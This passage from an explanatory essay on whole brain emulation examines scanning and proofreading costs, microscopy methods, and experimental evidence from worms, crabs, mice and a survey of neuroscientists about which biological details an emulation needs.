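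Laboratory experiments are the other way to find the rules. Researchers would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, preserve it at a chosen moment and measure its molecules. The LessWrong essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million would cost $5 to 10 billion. These figures also come from an appendix mostly written by Claude, and they are based on a rough guess that each measurement would cost $30 to $100, plus equipment.

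The lower figure is a sixth of the price of a typical leading supercomputer. A project would have to pay it only once, because most of the rules should carry over from one person to the next, apart from the effects of gene variants. Spending more would not remove the wait for the neurons to mature, which the essay estimates at one to three months per batch.

Nobody knows whether a million measurements would be enough. A million might be plenty if each type of neuron follows its own rule and few other things matter, but the number needed grows quickly if many factors interact. Testing every combination of 20 factors, each either high or low, takes about a million measurements, and testing every combination of 27 takes more than 100 million. Choosing experiments carefully would reduce these numbers, but only if most of the factors don't interact.

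Simulated measurements would cost more. The essay estimates $20,000 to $2 million each, and correcting its count of core-hours lowers this to $2,000 to $200,000. Even the lower range assumes a GPU version of the software, which nobody has written. But a simulation records every molecule throughout the experiment, while preserving a real neuron shows its state at only one moment.

### When a simple rule would fail

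A rule fails if it leaves out something that changes the outcome. Bartol and colleagues varied the concentration of PP1 from 0.65 to 5 micromolar, or from about 6 to 48 molecules in their spine, and the amount of active CaMKII changed drastically. A rule based only on calcium would give the same result for all of these spines. Adding PP1 to the rule would take little extra computation, but researchers would then need to know how much PP1 each synapse contains, which electron microscopy does not show.

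Averages can also mislead. Suppose a burst of activity doubles the strength of half the synapses that receive it and leaves the rest alone. A rule fitted to the average would strengthen every synapse by 50%, which never happens to any real synapse. Husar and colleagues tested a circuit with this kind of behaviour, in which an enzyme activates more of itself. In the molecular simulation, the circuit jumped at random between stable states, but under the standard equations for concentrations it settled into one and stayed there. A rule can include random jumps, but only if researchers know that they happen and how often.

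A simulation of a single spine would miss effects that depend on the rest of the cell. For example, many synapses share new proteins from the cell body, so strengthening one synapse may leave less for its neighbours. A rule that captures this would have to include the state of the dendrite or the whole cell. That adds little computation but makes the experiments much harder, because researchers would have to stimulate many synapses in different patterns and follow them for hours.

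Any mistakes in a molecular model also carry over to a rule fitted to it. For example, a CaMKII subunit binds calmodulin far more tightly once it has a phosphate attached. Researchers had suggested that this tighter binding helps CaMKII activate more of its subunits. Bartol and colleagues found in simulations that it did not, but that it made CaMKII activity last up to ten times longer if the trapped calmodulin also kept PP1 away from the phosphate. They call for experiments to measure how strongly calmodulin blocks PP1. Until this is measured, a rule fitted to the model could get the duration of CaMKII activity wrong by a factor of ten.

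Small errors matter more the longer an emulation runs. If a rule weakened synapses by an extra 0.1% each day, the error would be hard to notice after a week, but after a year the synapses would have lost about 31% of their strength. Real neurons counteract this drift by scaling their synapses up or down to keep their overall activity steady, and an emulation could do the same. But scaling restores only the overall level of activity, so it would not correct the errors in memory caused by a rule that strengthened the wrong synapses.

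## What must be scanned at each level, and what it costs

Researchers can study how a type of synapse or neuron behaves in the laboratory and reuse the results in every emulation, so a scan has to capture only what differs from one neuron or synapse to the next. For a spiking network, that is mostly the wiring. More detailed emulations also require data on ion channels, receptors and other molecules, and the standard microscope for mapping wiring cannot detect most of them.

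| Level | What the scan must add | What electron microscopy shows | What needs molecular labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Spiking network | Wiring, synapse sizes, cell types | Wiring and sizes, and often whether a synapse is excitatory | Neurotransmitters, many cell types |
| 5 Electrophysiology | Cell shapes, ion-channel densities, receptor types | Shapes | Channels and receptors |
| 6 Metabolome | Small molecules | Almost nothing | Most small molecules, though many wash out of preserved tissue |
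| 7 Proteome | Proteins and gene products | Almost nothing | Proteins and messenger RNA |

Level 6 may add less to the scanning than to the computing. Calcium levels, for example, change within milliseconds, so their values at the moment of death carry little information about the person, and an emulation could start from typical values. Proteins, however, last longer and help set the strength of each synapse.

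The cell properties in the table also take up little storage space; the difficulty is in measuring them in a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 LessWrong essay, allows about 100 bits for each synapse and 1,000 for each neuron's channel densities and other settings. That comes to 1.7 × 10^16 bits for the synapses and about 10^14 for the neurons, or roughly two petabytes in all.

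### Slicing tissue or swelling it

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the brain with heavy metals, cut or mill it into layers usually less than 100 nanometres thick, and image each layer. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers generally want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. Antibodies can mark only one or two particular proteins per layer in these images.

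Light microscopes can distinguish many more molecules, but they blur details smaller than about 200 to 300 nanometres. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) attached the proteins in mouse brain tissue to a water-absorbing gel, then loosened the tissue with heat and chemicals. The gel swelled about fourfold in every direction. A second gel held the tissue open while a third swelled it further, to about 16 times its original width. This gave an ordinary light microscope an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth.

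Two people then traced 37 stretches of axon, totalling 880 micrometres, without seeing a separate fluorescent marker that showed the correct paths. They went wrong once. In a larger sample of cortex, an annotator could connect 93% of spine heads to their dendrites.

Tavakoli and colleagues also used antibodies to label a type of calcium channel, NMDA receptors, and a protein found in gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. But the preparation destroys the binding sites of some proteins, and small amounts of a protein can go undetected. That is a particular problem for compartmental models, because building one requires knowing how many channels each stretch of membrane has.

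### Staining the same tissue again

A light microscope can separate only a few colours at once. To label more proteins, technicians image the tissue, remove or switch off the labels, apply new ones and image it again. According to the LessWrong essay, this method can image four to six proteins per round and about 20 over several rounds.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses repeated staining mainly to make neurons easier to trace. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a genetic technique that makes each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins, which serves as a barcode. Eighteen markers allow 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. A computer can use the barcodes to match pieces of a neuron even where the image has a gap. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues,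 2025) reports that the barcodes improved tracing in a pilot study of mouse hippocampus. The system can image more than 20 channels, but an 18-marker barcode would leave few of them for receptors and ion channels.

A human brain would need longer barcodes. Using 25 markers gives 34 million combinations. If a neuron connects to 5,000 others, the chance that one of them shares its barcode is about 1 in 6,700, which would affect some 12 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at about 10 million and note that the neurons' positions would help tell them apart. Delivery is a bigger problem, because the genes for the markers must reach nearly every neuron while the donor is alive. Viruses can carry the genes in, but the one Zanichelli and colleagues cite reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells from the bloodstream.

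*Thousandfold expansion microscopy* (Hu, Krah and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling method that works below the level of whole proteins. It anchors a protein's building blocks to a gel, cuts the chain that joins them and swells the gel a thousandfold. Neighbouring building blocks, normally 0.38 nanometres apart, would then be 380 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate. Such images might eventually let researchers identify proteins without a different antibody for each. But a human brain enlarged this way would fill 1.2 million cubic metres, so the method is better suited to samples of tissue.

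### Counting voxels and passes

A brain of volume V, imaged in cubes of width d, contains V/d³ voxels. The imaging time is then:

time = (V/d³) × passes ÷ (voxels per second × number of microscopes)

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an electron microscope with 91 beams can sustain up to 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime. One pass would take:

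| Voxel width | Voxels | Years for one microscope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 1.5 × 10^20 | 24,000 |
| 15 nm | 3.6 × 10^20 | 56,000 |
| 10 nm | 1.2 × 10^21 | 190,000 |
| 5 nm | 9.6 × 10^21 | 1.5 million |

Improving the resolution from 15 to 5 nanometres makes each voxel a third as wide, so imaging takes 3³, or 27, times as long. The same cubic rule applies in expansion microscopy, where tissue expanded twice as far fills eight times the volume.

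Scanning time increases only in proportion to the number of passes. At five proteins per pass, 20 proteins take 4 passes, 100 proteins take 20, and 1,000 proteins take 200. Both 20 and 200 passes are far beyond what current methods can do.

Later passes might not need such small voxels. The first pass already shows the outline of every cell, so a later pass may only need to show which synapse a protein belongs to. Tavakoli and colleagues found about one spine per cubic micrometre of cortex. If 40-nanometre voxels were enough to tell synapses apart, a later pass would take 1/64 as long as the first pass at 10 nanometres. Measuring where channels lie along a thin branch would probably need more detail.

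### The price of a mouse connectome

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* (2023) assesses what it would take to map a mouse brain by electron microscopy. According to Schons, it estimates that imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years. Computers would then trace the neurons, and people would correct the mistakes. This correction, known as proofreading, would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Payne adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically. Proofreading therefore accounts for roughly 86% to 95% of the total.

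Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or around three hours per neuron. At $7 to $21 billion, that works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the same report, say only that proofreading could cost more than $1 billion. Wages may explain the difference. At the $10 an hour they assume for outsourced work, 100,000 person-years would cost about $2 billion.

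AI has since made these figures look too high. PATHFINDER, a 2025 system from Google Research, increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. If it worked as well across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between $83 million and $250 million. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, provided expansion microscopy and barcodes also work at that scale.

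### The price of imaging a human brain

Three estimates put the cost of a human connectome at about $100 billion, but the figure means something different in each. For Zanichelli and colleagues, it is a budget threshold, equal to $1.16 per neuron. They show the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030, but the completed projects behind that trend mapped small animals' neurons, which are easier to trace. Schons gives a lower threshold of $1 billion, or about one cent per neuron.

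Schons also forecasts a cost of $100 billion for the first human connectome, by multiplying the cost of a first mouse connectome by 1,000. Later human connectomes would cost tens of billions. The forecast uses current prices for microscopes and storage, and assumes that proofreading will be almost fully automated.

The LessWrong essay estimates that imaging would cost $100 billion with electron microscopy and $4 billion with a faster form of expansion microscopy. Both figures match the cost of buying enough microscopes to finish in one year. For electron microscopy, 190,000 machines at $500,000 each would cost $95 billion. But $500,000 is the lowest price that Zanichelli and colleagues give for an advanced electron microscope, while the count of 190,000 assumes the speed of a 91-beam machine. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman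 and Koene, 2025) puts an earlier 61-beam model at about $4 million. At that price, 190,000 machines would cost $760 billion.

The $4 billion estimate starts from the speed Tavakoli and colleagues achieved, at which one microscope would need about 900,000 years. It then assumes a 56-fold speedup, based on ExA-SPIM, a microscope that lights up one thin sheet of tissue at a time. Collins and colleagues judge ExA-SPIM too coarse for this work. Even after 24-fold expansion, its voxels would cover about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres of the original tissue. Nobody has yet combined its speed with the necessary resolution.

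The comparison by Collins and colleagues includes light-sheet microscopes with small enough voxels, so we can use it to check whether $4 billion is plausible. The last column below gives the number of microscopes needed to finish one pass in a year, multiplied by the price of each.

| Method | Microscope-years | Price of each | Microscopes for a one-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, 91 beams | 190,000 | $0.5 to $4 million | $95 to $760 billion |
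| Electron, faster single-beam design | 333,000 | $500,000 | $167 billion |
| Expansion, two sweeping light-sheet designs | 373,000 to 545,000 | $104,000 to $120,000 | $39 to $65 billion |
| Expansion at the speed of ExA-SPIM | 16,000 | $175,000 to $250,000 | $2.8 to $4 billion |
| Expansion, with layers dissolved after imaging | 11,400 | $300,000 | $3.4 billion |

The $4 billion figure in the last row is also hypothetical. The technique's developers tested it on a mouse olfactory bulb expanded twofold, which was too little to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough, and note that no good method exists yet for cutting up large pieces of expanded tissue. Huffman works at E11 Bio, which would benefit if expansion microscopy replaced electron microscopy.

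The one-year deadline raises all these figures. A five-year scan would need a fifth as many microscopes, though each would cost more to maintain. But the table leaves out preparing the tissue, which the LessWrong essay estimates would take 1,000 to 2,000 people one year.

It also leaves out storage. Collins and colleagues calculate that the raw images would fill $2.3 billion worth of hard disks at 18 nanometres and one byte per voxel. At 10 nanometres, the disks would cost about $13 billion. Software can already compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons much harder to trace, which would reduce the $13 billion to about $100 million.

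### Proofreading a human brain

Proofreading could easily cost more than the cheaper imaging methods. In the largest sample of human cortex mapped so far, experts needed over 3.5 hours to proofread each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours and cost $3 trillion at $10 an hour.

An 84-fold improvement would bring this down to $36 billion. But at the speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, a human brain would take 18 billion hours. If a proofreader must be paid for each of those hours, the total would be about $180 billion. Schons's forecast of $100 billion therefore requires software considerably better than PATHFINDER, or barcodes that remove most of the work.

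### Inferring what the scan did not measure

A scan may not need to measure every property directly, because some can be estimated from visible structure. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (Holler et al., 2021) recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. The strength of a synapse increased roughly in proportion to its size, so an emulator could estimate synaptic strengths from the images that show the wiring. However, the recordings covered only one kind of connection in one part of the cortex, and the rule would overestimate the strength of silent synapses, which look like working ones.

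Software can also learn to predict where proteins are. Tavakoli and colleagues used about 13,650 excitatory synapses to train a neural network to predict antibody labels for two synaptic proteins from images of the tissue's structure alone. On new tissue, detecting synapses from the predicted labels scored 0.92 against human annotations, where 1 means no missed synapses and no false ones. A project could label a small part of the brain with antibodies and predict those two proteins everywhere else.

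This worked because the proteins belong to structures that are visible anyway. Tavakoli and colleagues didn't try it on inhibitory synapses, which are harder to see. Most ion channels are probably even harder to infer from the shape of a cell.

For channels, researchers could instead identify each neuron's type and use that type's average properties. They would measure the averages once, in other brains. If there were 5,000 types with 1,000 bits of settings each, the averages would take less than a megabyte to store. The scan would need only enough labels to tell the types apart. However, this method erases differences between neurons of the same type, including those that came from the person's experience.

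### The risk of leaving something out

If a model turns out to be too simple, its builders can add detail and run it again. But scanning destroys the brain, so they cannot rescan it for a molecule they missed. For a generic emulation, they could pay the full cost again to scan another donor, but if they were emulating a particular person, the missing information would be lost.

The LessWrong essay therefore recommends scanning at least one whole mouse brain first, and probably many, to check that the resulting emulations work. These checks would catch many omissions, but perhaps not those that matter only in humans or only after years of learning.

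The choice of microscope affects how much researchers can recover later. Some electron microscopy methods keep the slices on tape, so technicians can return to a region and image it at higher magnification. Others cut or mill away each layer after imaging it. The fastest expansion method in the table also dissolves the tissue as it goes, so researchers couldn't stain it again if a new protein turned out to matter, and would find it hard to do several rounds of staining at all.

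Payne expects that large projects will have to process images as they arrive, because storing all the raw data would be too expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that early projects should keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells, since nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. Because compression can save so much, keeping the images looks like an inexpensive precaution, but they can only preserve what the stains made visible.

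### How much the level of detail changes the cost

Suppose that a spiking network needs labels for five proteins, a compartmental model 20 and a proteome model 1,000. At five proteins per pass, they need one, four and 200 passes, so imaging for the proteome model costs 200 times as much as for the spiking network. If the proteome model also needs 5-nanometre voxels instead of 15-nanometre ones, it needs 27 times as many voxels, and the ratio rises to 5,400. The computing estimate in the corrected 2008 table is ten million times as high for the proteome model as for the spiking network.

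The total cost of a scan varies less between levels than the cost of imaging does, because every level from spiking networks up needs the same wiring diagram and therefore the same proofreading. For example, if one imaging pass costs $4 billion and proofreading costs $36 billion, going from one pass to 20 raises the total from $40 billion to $116 billion, about threefold. If proofreading were free, the total would rise 20-fold. The choice of microscope can affect the cost more than the number of passes or the proofreading, since for a single pass the most expensive option in the table costs over 200 times as much as the cheapest.

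## Evidence from living brains about which details matter

Experiments on real nervous systems can help decide which details are worth scanning and simulating, but they seldom settle the question directly. If blocking a molecule changes behaviour, an emulation has to reproduce the molecule's effect, but it could perhaps do so with one adjustable number instead of simulating the molecule. If healthy animals have widely varying amounts of a molecule, an emulation may not need to match the exact amount, though it may still need to include the molecule.

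### Memories that survive cold

Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. According to *Structural brain preservation*, the brain's electrical activity stops temporarily without major effects on long-term memory or personality. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues surveyed 29 patients whose circulation had stopped for 17 to 54 minutes. The patients' answers averaged 3.01 on a scale where 3 meant "not much change", and their informants' answers, usually given by a spouse, averaged 3.00. Scores for memory alone were also close to 3.

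That result is reassuring for patients, but it comes from a questionnaire rather than a memory test, and 16 of the 45 people contacted did not reply. The electrical silence may also be incomplete. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports slow waves during the arrest in three of the nine patients with usable recordings.

German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, cooled slices of mouse brain to −196 °C in an ice-free, glassy state that stops both electrical activity and the movement of molecules. After rewarming, synapses in the hippocampus could still undergo long-term potentiation. Strong stimulation raised their response to 138% of its starting level, compared with 158% in fresh slices, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team also cooled whole mouse brains,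 and about one attempt in three yielded working tissue.

Nobody tested whether a mouse remembered anything. In worms, a learned behaviour did survive cryopreservation and revival, but *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that no independent group has replicated the result.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity, so a scan can ignore the voltages at the moment of death. They provide almost no evidence about whether an emulation needs to simulate molecules. Cooling holds molecules still without removing them, so a memory stored in the states of proteins could survive cooling as well as one stored in wiring.

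Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) note in *What are memories made of?* that spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the spines' visible shape presumably marks those places, which suggests that an emulation may need more detail than shape alone.

### Different channels, same rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of neurons that controls the muscles of the stomach. In one of the patterns these neurons produce, the pyloric rhythm, three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit. They tried five or six strengths for each of seven synapses, and five or six variants of each neuron with different densities of ion channels.

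They then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of the bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 versions, or 2.2%, all 15 fell within the range measured in the lobsters. Some of these versions produced nearly identical rhythms even though many of their channel densities and synaptic strengths differed by a factor of three or more.

Real circuits vary too. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the circuit's parameters. In *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009) found that messenger RNA levels for ion channels varied three- to ninefold in one type of crab heart neuron. Researchers dispute how closely the models reflect real animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs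 and colleagues use their own experiments and models to examine the 2004 conclusion critically.

The result is fairly good evidence that a circuit can work without each channel density matching a particular animal's, which is relevant to how precisely a scan must measure those densities. It does not show that an emulation can leave the channels out and use point neurons, because all 20 million models include channels, with eight kinds of current in each neuron.

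Almost 98% of the combinations of channel densities failed, so the densities still have to be matched to one another. This is a problem for the plan to give every neuron the average properties of its type. Suppose a neuron fires correctly only if the densities of two channels multiply to 16. A neuron with densities of 2 and 8 works, and so does one with 8 and 2, but averaging them gives 5 and 5, which multiply to 25. Tobin and colleagues found that many pairs of channels vary together, so researchers would need to measure complete combinations in single cells rather than average each channel separately.

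An emulation of a particular individual may need that individual's own combination of ion channel densities. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* reports that the pyloric rhythm is similar across animals at moderate temperatures but differs between them at extreme ones. An emulation with other workable densities might therefore behave like the original until something unusual happened, such as a fever or a dose of a drug.

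Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models of a stomach circuit, all with similar rhythms, and randomly changed the conductances of their ion channels and synapses. Some models tolerated the changes better than others, but in all 100, changing the channels disrupted the rhythm more easily than changing the synapses. For this circuit, that favours the electrophysiology level over a spiking network with simpler neurons. The evidence is weaker for the cortex, because the stomach circuit depends unusually heavily on neurons that can produce bursts by themselves.

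The same cluster of neurons provides some evidence against the need to divide neurons into many compartments. In *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017) studied a crab neuron whose branches vary considerably from animal to animal. They estimated its length constant at over 1.5 millimetres, so voltages fade little across the cell, and a single compartment may represent it well. In a human pyramidal neuron, by contrast, an input can shrink about fortyfold between the spine and the cell body.

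### Noise and the precision of synapses

A spike often fails to release any neurotransmitter at a synapse, and the response varies even when neurotransmitter is released. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard, a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so the model doesn't need to store a synapse's strength to six decimal places.

In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how much precision is worth storing for a synapse's size. In a tiny block of rat hippocampus, they looked for axons that had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had the same history of activity, so any difference in size would show how imprecisely the brain sets it. The paired synapses were nearly the same size. Since sizes across the tissue ranged about 60-fold, the researchers calculated that there were at least 26 distinguishable sizes, which take 4.7 bits per synapse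 to store.

Storing the strengths of 1.7 × 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would take about 100 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes per synapse to record both strengths and connections, which would take 1,360 terabytes. Noise and limited precision are therefore strong evidence that an emulation can use coarse numbers for fixed synapses, and probably 16-bit arithmetic.

Learning requires finer changes in synapse strength than the 26 sizes can represent. The sizes span a 60-fold range, so each is about 17% larger than the one below it. A typical learning rule might strengthen a synapse by 0.6% at a time, and a program that rounded to the nearest size would lose every such change. To keep these changes, it would have to store more digits or round up or down at random in a way that preserved them on average.

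Noise is a much weaker argument for leaving out mechanisms. Random variations partly cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs, while errors in the same direction accumulate. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 inputs that each vary independently by 50%, and the model makes every input 5% too strong. The random variation in the total is 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16 times the size of one input, while the error is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 times that size. The error is a tenth of the noise at each synapse but about three times the noise in the total. Neuromodulators affect many synapses in the same way, so leaving one out could easily cause this kind of error.

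### Signals outside the worm's wiring

Some of the best evidence that wiring is not enough comes from the worm *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded over 30 seconds. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all pairs in the head, and 1,310 met their strict standard for a reliable response.

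The team then simulated the experiment with the worm's connectome, taking connection strengths from anatomy and their signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. The predicted response sizes had an R² below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs to the recordings improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

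Part of the problem was that some signals bypass the synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that can drift through the tissue to receptors on other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides in this way. Fifty-three neuron pairs that had responded reliably in normal worms did not respond in the mutants. Wiring also predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, as expected if fewer signals bypassed the synapses.

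A later model makes wiring look much more useful. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a simple linear model that allows connections only where the worm has synapses and estimates their strengths from recordings. In animals held back for testing, the model captured neural responses 92% as well as the reproducibility of those responses allowed. Shuffling the wiring made the model much worse, and adding connections where the worm has no synapses did not improve it.

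The two results are compatible if the connectome shows fairly well which neurons can influence which, but not how strongly. A fitted strength can also include the effect of a neuropeptide. If neuron A sends a peptide to C, and synapses also link A to B and B to C, strengthening those two links could reproduce the peptide's effect. This is evidence that a model that needs little computing power could be enough, at least for the half-minute after each stimulus in worms that were held still. But it also suggests that scanning may not provide all the data needed, because the strengths came from recordings of living worms, and nobody can stimulate 86 billion human neurons one by one. The evidence from flies is more hopeful. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) predicted activity in the motion pathways without measuring the properties of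 each neuron.

The peptide signals could be very widespread. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, counted one neuron as linked to another if the first makes a peptide that the second has a receptor for and both have fibres in the same bundle. These links join 34% of all possible pairs of neurons, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the peptide-linked pairs also have a chemical synapse.

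This map shows possible signals, inferred mostly from gene expression. Randi and colleagues found reliable responses, by any route, in only 6% of the pairs they tested, although their method would have missed slow or weak effects. They also caution that diffusion may work better in a worm than in a larger brain, where distance could limit the speed, strength and reach of peptides.

Even if peptides matter as much in humans, simulating them need not require much computation. Linking 34% of all pairs of human neurons would create about 2.5 × 10^21 connections, but a model could track peptide concentrations instead. If it divided the brain into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, tracked 100 peptides in each, and updated each concentration ten times a second using 100 operations per update, it would need about 10^14 FLOP/s. Calculating how every neuron responds to every peptide at the same rate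 would raise the total to about 10^16 FLOP/s, or 0.1% of the computation for a spiking network.

The worm evidence therefore moderately supports adding a few of level 6's molecules to a spiking network, but gives very little support for simulating 100 molecules in every compartment. Adding those few molecules would make the scan harder, because it would have to show which neurons have which receptors.

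### Drugs and gene variants

Drugs that change sleep, mood or learning show that their target molecules matter. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite 50 approved drugs that act on neuropeptide receptors, including insomnia treatments that block orexin, a peptide that promotes wakefulness. An emulation might reproduce the effect of these insomnia drugs by reducing one number, the relevant neurons' sensitivity to orexin.

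A model would need more than the current serotonin level to reproduce the effects of many antidepressants. Fluoxetine, for example, begins to block serotonin reabsorption within hours, but a patient's mood usually takes weeks to improve. If mood in the model depended only on the current serotonin level, it would improve at once. The model needs at least one more variable for whatever adapts over those weeks, but it may not need to include the molecules that do the adapting.

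Experiments with drugs that block protein synthesis support a similar conclusion about memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that these drugs disrupt a new memory if an animal receives them during or shortly after training, but have no effect on recall when given six or more days after training. A learning rule could imitate this by letting each change fade unless a "new protein" variable was high enough in the first hours. The experiments are good evidence that an emulation needs such a variable to learn normally, but weak evidence that it must simulate the proteins. They give no reason to simulate protein synthesis in an emulation that only has to recall old memories for a short time.

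A modeller can test whether one number is enough to represent a drug's effect by fitting it to one dose and then predicting the effects of other doses, longer treatments and combinations with other drugs. If the predictions fail, the model needs more variables, and the failures may show which ones.

Gene variants are harder to interpret because they act throughout life. For example, people with one faulty copy of SYNGAP1, a gene for a protein at excitatory synapses, usually have an intellectual disability, but some of the damage may come from how the brain developed. That damage would already be present in the wiring, so a level 4 scan would capture it. Giving a drug to an adult, or switching a gene off in an adult animal, is a better test of what the running brain needs.

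A molecule may still matter even if a variant of it has no visible effect. Prinz and colleagues predict that some mutations will have little effect because other channels or synapses compensate. An emulation that left out both the molecule and the compensation could still go wrong.

### Glia

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are roughly as numerous as neurons. Some wrap axons in a fatty layer called myelin, which makes spikes travel faster. Others, called astrocytes, clear away neurotransmitter and potassium, and respond to nearby activity with calcium signals that last for seconds. Neuroscientists dispute how much astrocytes signal back to neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say the functional importance of glia "remains poorly understood".

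Showing that a brain works badly without glia would not prove that an emulation needs them. A computer fails without its cooling fan, but software that emulates the computer does not need one. A model can assume that astrocytes clear away neurotransmitter on time. It can also represent myelin, which electron microscope images already show, as a shorter delay on each connection. Better evidence for including glia would be an astrocyte signal that changes what neurons do and that nobody can predict from the neurons' own recent activity.

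If glia matter, the extra computing could be modest. Simulating 86 billion glial cells with 1,000 state variables each, updated ten times a second at 100 operations per update, takes about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the total for five-compartment neurons. The evidence on glia so far gives little reason to prefer any level of detail.

### What neuroscientists think memories are made of

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024 and received 312 responses. Of these, 33 came from researchers who study the physical traces of memory and 279 from people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were only 12% and 7% respectively. One of the team, Kendziorra, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation. But the invitation mentioned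 only the neuroscience of memory, so preservation enthusiasts were probably no more likely than others to respond.

Of the respondents who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Respondents also judged which features researchers would have to measure to read a memory from a static snapshot of a brain, with options from the quantum states of molecules to structures about 500 nanometres across. Most thought that atomic details were unnecessary and that the largest structures were needed, but they did not agree on a cut-off in between.

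A majority also thought that researchers would have to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This can be consistent with the answer about synapses. Receptors are molecules, so a respondent could think that an emulation needs only synaptic strengths but that a scan needs molecular labels to find them. The survey weakly supports level 4 for the simulation and something finer for the scan. The evidence is weak because the survey collects opinions, and some of those who agreed about synapses added comments such as "wild speculation".

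Respondents also estimated the probability that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among the memory researchers and 50% among the conference group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The median probability of an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memories was 40% if researchers had a structural map of the animal's brain and recordings from other members of its species. It rose to 62% if they also had detailed recordings of that animal's own brain cells.

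## Tests that model the same circuit at different levels of detail

The most direct way to test how much detail a brain model needs is to model one circuit at several levels of detail, fit every version to the same data, and see when removing detail starts to make the predictions worse. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed this test in 2008. They argued that if a model reproduces what some part of the brain computes, then scale separation holds in that part at the model's level of detail or a coarser one. They suggested starting with the retina, because it is accessible and neuroscientists understand it fairly well. Most attempts since then have used other visual circuits, in mice, flies and young fish.

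### Mouse visual cortex with and without dendrites

In *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (2018), Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues modelled 45,000 neurons in layer 4 of the mouse's visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes through the thalamus. The 10,000 neurons at the centre had roughly 100 to 200 compartments each. The team then built two versions with only leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, keeping every connection and input the same. In one, the synapses acted instantly, and in the other their current faded over time. The team tuned all three versions the same way, on half a second of moving stripes and half a second of grey screen, and then tested them on other stimuli, including films.

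Average firing rates were similar in all three models. The clearest differences were in the rhythm of the whole network and in how much of a neuron's excitation came from the thalamus rather than from within the cortex.

| | Thalamus's share of excitation | Network rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from mice | 0.36 | Prominent |
| Compartmental neurons | 0.41 | About 20 Hz |
| Point neurons, instant synapses | 0.53 | Largely absent |
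| Point neurons, fading synapses | 0.68 | 10 to 20 Hz |

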